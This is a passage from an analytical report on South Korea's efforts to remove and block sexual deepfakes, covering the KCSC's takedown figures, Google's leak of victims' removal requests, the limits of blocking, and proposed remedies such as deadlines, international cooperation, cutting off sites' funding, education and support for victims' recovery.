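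But removals more than doubled in 2024 because victims, journalists and volunteers were all looking for deepfakes during the crisis. Some decline was likely afterwards whatever the platforms did, and removals in 2025 were still 73 percent higher than in 2023. Users may also have moved to services that don't have to report. Victims' need for help with deletion did not fall with the platforms' removals, as the Support Center's deletion cases rose by 5.9 percent in 2025. The number of blocked uploads for 2024 would help test the government's explanation, because blocked uploads should have risen in 2025 if the filters caused the fall.

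KCSC's voluntary removals nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, but this may not mean that cooperation improved. KCSC had no members able to vote until 12 March, so its staff may simply have relied more on informal requests, as they did during the 2021 vacancy.

### The Google disclosure

A request for deletion can itself expose the victim. Victims and the organisations that help them have asked Google to remove illegal sexual content from its search results. In August 2026, the South Korean government learned that Google had passed such requests to an outside research project, which had published them on its website. The published information included names, workplaces and contact details, according to *Korea demands years of Google records over sex-crime victim data exposure* (Jung, 2026).

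The site also showed the web addresses. Advocacy groups that called a protest outside Google's Seoul office said it had published requests in full, including some from government bodies, and had made the footage easier to find. Their criticism is reasonable, because a list of links that victims want removed also shows people where to find the videos. The reports describe the footage as illegally filmed and don't say whether any of it was deepfakes, but victims of deepfakes send Google the same kind of request.

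The gender equality ministry dates its discovery to 25 August. It hadn't noticed the problem itself and found out only when a news outlet asked about it, according to the newspaper Segye Ilbo. KCSC learned of it the next day and, as 박 reported, took several steps:

- It asked the research site to delete 42 posts. For 16 of these, which the ministry had submitted for review, it asked for deletion before the formal review and then requested an access block.
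- It asked Google to remove search results connected with KCSC, and to have posts about KCSC's own earlier deletion requests taken off the site.
- It told 12 foreign operators, including Google, Meta, X and TikTok, as well as Cloudflare, to protect the information it sends them and not to pass it on. KCSC's correction requests can contain victims' personal details.
- On 12 September it alerted three international networks, including INHOPE, which connects hotlines for reporting child abuse material, and asked whether other countries had seen similar cases. It also asked NCMEC for help.

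The site blocked all the records involving Korean people and support organisations at about 1 a.m. on 7 September, 13 days after the ministry's discovery. KCSC aims for 24 hours. This case should have been easier than most, because the operator was a research project that worked with Google and the government knew exactly what it wanted removed.

The number of victims is unclear. Officials found about 20 records that could identify someone, but some were duplicates. By 9 September, the site or the authorities had deleted or blocked about 200 items, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua. That total can exceed KCSC's 42 posts because others also asked for removals.

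Google apologised. It said its principle was not to share victims' personal information with the site, and that it had asked the operator to delete the information as soon as it found out, according to The Korea Times' *Gender ministry weighs legal action against Google over data leak* (2026). South Korea's privacy regulator is investigating whether Google passed on such information routinely or through a human or technical error, the news site NewsTomato reported. Google has promised in writing not to share material from future Korean deletion requests, and the ministry has asked it to disclose any similar cases since 2018.

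## Whether blocking protects victims

When a foreign site ignores KCSC, KCSC can have Korean internet providers block the site without a suspect or a trial. The alternative is to wait for the police to find whoever posted the video, which they often fail to do. According to Human Rights Now, police made arrests in 530 of the 1,202 deepfake cases they recorded in 2024, or 44 percent.

KCSC told the group that it believed its 24-hour system was the only one of its kind in the world. Australia at least comes close, since its online safety regulator can order a platform to remove material within 24 hours. Kim Byung-joon of KCSC argued for speed at the Amnesty forum in August 2026, saying that each item contained a victim's daily life and dignity, and that it had been wretched to hear victims' pain during the ten-month vacancy and be unable to act, 박 reported for Pressian.

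Blocking also denies access to the viewers who can do the most damage, the classmates and relatives in Korea who could recognise the victim. The government found 1,316 working sites that were in Korean or had a category for Korean content, with an estimated 2.15 million videos of Koreans. iNews24 reported that some videos were posted with the victim's name, job, home area and contact details.

A block mainly stops people who follow a link from a friend or come across the page by chance. Korea bans pornography sites in general, so regular visitors may already use a VPN and not notice one more block. The KCSC's announcements don't include how many Korean visitors a site loses after a block, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

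### Sixty addresses from Busan

Ahn Na-hyeon, a team leader at Busan's support centre for victims, thinks blocking within Korea has practically no effect. In May 2025 her centre asked KCSC to block about 60 addresses that showed victims' footage. Only two were blocked within a month, she wrote in the proceedings of a September 2025 forum at the National Assembly. She said that KCSC reviewed requests quickly, but that blocking stalled afterwards because the law doesn't clearly let KCSC force internet providers to act.

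KCSC probably lost the ability to make decisions between mid-May and mid-June 2025, so many of the 60 requests may never have reached a vote. Some addresses may also have been for single pages on large platforms, and providers can't block those pages individually. The result was terrible for the people in the footage, but it is weak evidence about how well blocking works when KCSC has enough members.

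Ahn also objects that KCSC asks for the victim's real name and identity document. This takes time and gives the victim another reason to fear a leak. Google's disclosure of removal requests has since made that fear more reasonable. KCSC presumably wants to confirm that the person objecting is the person in the video. But it doesn't need her identity document when its own monitors find a deepfake, so it may be able to do without it in obvious cases.

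### Deletion totals and recovery

Kim Yeo-jin, who heads the non-profit Korea Cyber Sexual Violence Response Center, told the Amnesty forum that for ten years the government had presented its deletion system and yearly deletion totals as its achievements. Victims who had put their hopes in that system got no relief, and nobody could even identify the offender.

The police identify some offenders. Human Rights Now puts their arrest rate for deepfake cases at 79 percent in the first half of 2025, although some of those arrests were probably for cases from 2024, and the rate covers only cases the police know about. Lee Eun-ui, a lawyer who represents victims of sexual crimes, told 김 and 안 that victims do much of the work of gathering clues, and may hesitate to take legal action if they don't expect a punishment or compensation that matches the harm.

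KCSC could fairly reply that catching offenders isn't its job. But Kim is right that the totals don't measure how victims are doing. KCSC had issued 19,197 correction requests for sexual deepfakes in 2026 by October, and that count doesn't show whether the victims were back at school or afraid to leave the house.

Heo Min-sook, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, wants the government to develop "victim-centred indicators". These would measure when a victim's suffering ended and how quickly she returned to daily life, as well as how quickly the video was deleted. Monash Lens' *The paradox of digital safety* similarly argues that progress should be judged by whose safety it protects, not only by speed or efficiency. It cites the halt in KCSC's decisions as an example, but dates it to mid-2024, about a year too early.

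Heo's proposed indicators would be better for judging the whole system than for judging KCSC alone, because recovery depends on many people besides KCSC. Whether a victim's family blames her or her friends stand by her may affect her recovery more than how quickly the deepfake is deleted.

Data on how victims fare would be practical to collect. The Support Center helped 1,616 victims of sexual deepfakes and similar edited images in 2025, 871 of whom were already receiving its help. It could ask the same people every few months whether they had returned to school or work and whether they still searched for the video. Comparing victims whose video was deleted with those whose video was only blocked would be informative but not conclusive, because the videos that sites refuse to delete may also be the ones that spread furthest.

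### What victims have said

Few victims have spoken publicly, and the available accounts of deepfake cases concern the Support Center, not KCSC. Kim, a 33-year-old member of the military identified only by her surname, told the news agency AFP that people had shared deepfakes of her in 2024 on encrypted apps that the Support Center's specialists couldn't reach. She still said she felt "healed" by the center's support, which included money for a trauma diagnosis to use as court evidence, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea’s women web sleuths fight AI deepfake porn* (2026). She may not be typical, since the article is about the center and its staff may have suggested her.

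Another woman, whom 김 and 안 call A, heard from a friend that people in a Telegram room were sharing a sexual deepfake made from one of her social media photos. The Support Center obtained the image through the room's address, put her in touch with the police and watched for new copies. The institute that runs the center published this account, which doesn't cover how A felt a year later.

A third case shows how much harm can continue offline, though it involves real footage rather than a deepfake. A former partner secretly filmed a woman, and the video circulated with her name and year of birth. She became so afraid of messages that she stopped setting the alarm on her phone. A colleague who had seen the video spread the story at work, her employer pressured her, and she left. Her family asked how she had been behaving for such a thing to happen. 백 and 박, who take the case from the same institute's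 guidebook, advise people who find such a video not to tell the victim but to report it to KCSC or the police, or ask a support centre how to help. An early block might have kept the colleague from seeing the video, but blocking it after that could not have stopped the gossip.

There seems to be no survey or interview study of people who asked the KCSC for a takedown. The education ministry's survey asked students in general, not victims, what help victims need. 백 and 박 reviewed the literature and consulted researchers, lawyers and support workers. These experts can describe common problems but can't say how often blocking brings victims relief.

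### Who decides what is illegal

The KCSC rules content illegal before any court has reviewed it, and critics have long called this censorship by an administrative body. Frank La Rue, then the UN's special rapporteur on free expression, raised this concern in 2011. In February 2012, South Korea's Constitutional Court upheld the provision that authorizes correction requests, in a case that began with a blogger's posts about waste in cement.

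The objection is much weaker for sexual deepfakes than for posts about cement. Making a sexual deepfake carries up to seven years in prison, and possessing or watching one up to three, so a block doesn't stop anyone in Korea from watching something legal. KCSC's members mostly have to decide whether the video shows a real person and whether she agreed to it. They can get this wrong, but the decision requires less judgment about the value of speech than a defamation case does.

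Ahn answers the objection by arguing that platforms profit from free expression while ignoring the victims whose lives their services destroy. That may be true of some companies, but it doesn't settle whether the KCSC or a court should decide.

The objection is stronger in cases near the edge of the criminal law. KCSC also handles sexual violations of a person's right to her own image that are comparable to digital sex crimes. 백 and 박 describe posts that put a woman's ordinary photo and personal details next to a sex video of somebody else, so that viewers think she is the person in the video. The law against false videos doesn't cover this, although the harm can be just as great. If KCSC removes such a post, it does so because its members judge the post comparable to a crime. Seoul's support centre told Human Rights Now that it can be hard to tell whether AI images of children are creative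 work or exploitation.

The government's plan of August 2026 would move some decisions further from a court. It would let the gender equality minister demand that internet providers block sites that persistently refuse to delete illegal footage, iNews24 reported. This power would have been useful during the vacancy, because it doesn't need a vote by KCSC's members. But KCSC's structure is meant to keep such decisions away from the government. Requiring a court to confirm each block within a few days would keep most of the speed.

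Legal categories can also leave victims with less protection. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team at the Seoul police, told the Amnesty forum that the Supreme Court had recently ruled that a child's face on an adult's body does not count as child sexual exploitation material. Such deepfakes are still illegal, and KCSC can still act on them. But since 2024 the police have been required to ask KCSC to delete child sexual exploitation material, and they may no longer have to do so for these deepfakes. Children and teenagers were 46 percent of the deepfake victims the Support Center helped in 2024.

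### What the other remedies would fix

Hwang Young-gi, president of the children's charity ChildFund Korea, said at the September 2025 forum that the legal duty to remove material "without delay" is so vague that it's hard to hold a platform responsible even if it takes months. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove material. Australia's regulator usually asks informally first, then can send the platform or the person who posted the material a notice requiring removal within 24 hours, with fines for ignoring it.

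A fixed deadline would shorten the wait on services that obey the law. Platforms could also make reporting easier. According to 박 (2026), in *웃고 넘긴 AI 딥페이크, 누군가에겐 범죄…플랫폼 책임 어디까지*, none of the large platforms has a separate option for reporting deepfakes, because their rules already cover sexual content. Neither change would do much about pornography sites that ignore every request.

Jeon Yun-jeong, another researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, wants KCSC to complete everything from review to confirmed deletion within 24 hours. In the long run, she wants a single system to connect the police, KCSC, the ministries and companies, and she points to Australia's regulator as a model. Victims would no longer have to work out which body does what. But disputes over appointments have twice stopped KCSC, and under a single system another dispute could stop even more of the work.

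International cooperation is the remedy that most directly addresses content KCSC can block but not delete. The Support Center told Human Rights Now that its work with American organisations had raised the deletion rate on US servers from zero to 40 percent. More of the material then began to arrive through servers in third countries, and deletion became difficult again. Jeon reports 4,390 deletions through international cooperation in 2024, up from 165 in 2023. That is still a small number compared with the 165,095 deletion requests the center made in the first half of 2024 alone.

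Cho wants South Korea to join the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty that 81 countries had ratified by November 2025. South Korea declared its interest in 2022 and received an invitation in 2023, but had not joined by August 2026, according to The Korea Times. Members agree to make certain acts crimes, to secure electronic evidence and to help each other's investigators. Joining would therefore help more with identifying offenders, the problem Kim Yeo-jin complained about, than with deletion. It could still lead to deletion if the police found a site's operator and the original files. Cho's other proposal, for "Korean desks" in the countries where the big platforms are based, would also mainly speed up investigations.

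**Cutting off the money.** Won Min-kyung, the gender equality minister, told 이데일리 in September 2026 that deleting illegal footage piece by piece had its limits and that the government had to disable the sites themselves. If that worked, fewer blocked sites would return under new addresses. The government counted 40,686 banner ads on 1,674 sites, mostly for gambling and prostitution. Police have investigated 126 sites since 2021 and found about 30.4 billion won in criminal proceeds, or roughly 240 million won per site.

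The government plans to ban advertising on these sites, freeze their operators' bank accounts, and make opening such a site a crime in itself. The advertising ban may achieve the least, because businesses that sell illegal gambling or prostitution are already breaking the law. Freezing accounts looks more promising, at least while operators use Korean banks. None of these measures would affect Telegram rooms where teenagers swap deepfakes for free.

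A ZDNet Korea headline from 22 September 2026 reported that the number of illegal sites had fallen by 29 percent, with 32 operators arrested and 2.7 billion won recovered. The arrests probably contributed more to the drop than the new plan, which was a month old and still needed changes to the law.

**Education.** Prevention is the only remedy on this list that could work in private rooms, which KCSC can't see. Cho said many of the young suspects he arrests tell him they didn't know it was a serious crime, and he blames poor education. 백 and 박 disagree, concluding from the education ministry's survey that teenagers already know that digital sex crimes are wrong and how much these crimes hurt victims. Both could be right, since suspects have an obvious reason to plead ignorance and the ministry published its survey in December 2024, after months of news about deepfakes.

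The disagreement affects what schools should teach. A lesson about the law could help teenagers who don't know it. If they know it and make deepfakes anyway, it makes more sense to follow 백 and 박's proposal to address students as bystanders and teach them what happens to a victim when people pass on the video, gossip or blame her. Kim Yeo-jin goes further and says no amount of removal will be enough without more gender equality in schools and society.

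**Support for recovery.** Kim Yeo-jin also told the forum that victims need a way to go on living even if nobody can delete every copy. She sees the most important part of the response as helping victims understand that the crime was not their fault and making sure the people around them don't blame them. This kind of support comes closest to what Heo wants to measure, and it can help when deletion and blocking have both failed.

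A centre in Seoul that brings together 14 agencies offers free, unlimited counselling and normally pays up to 15 million won in medical costs. Victims of digital sex crimes go there before they request deletion, so that they also get psychological care and don't focus only on the video. Victims outside Seoul may get less help. 백 and 박 found large differences between the regional support centres and recommended two or three more staff for most of them, on top of the three the ministry planned to assign to each from 2026.
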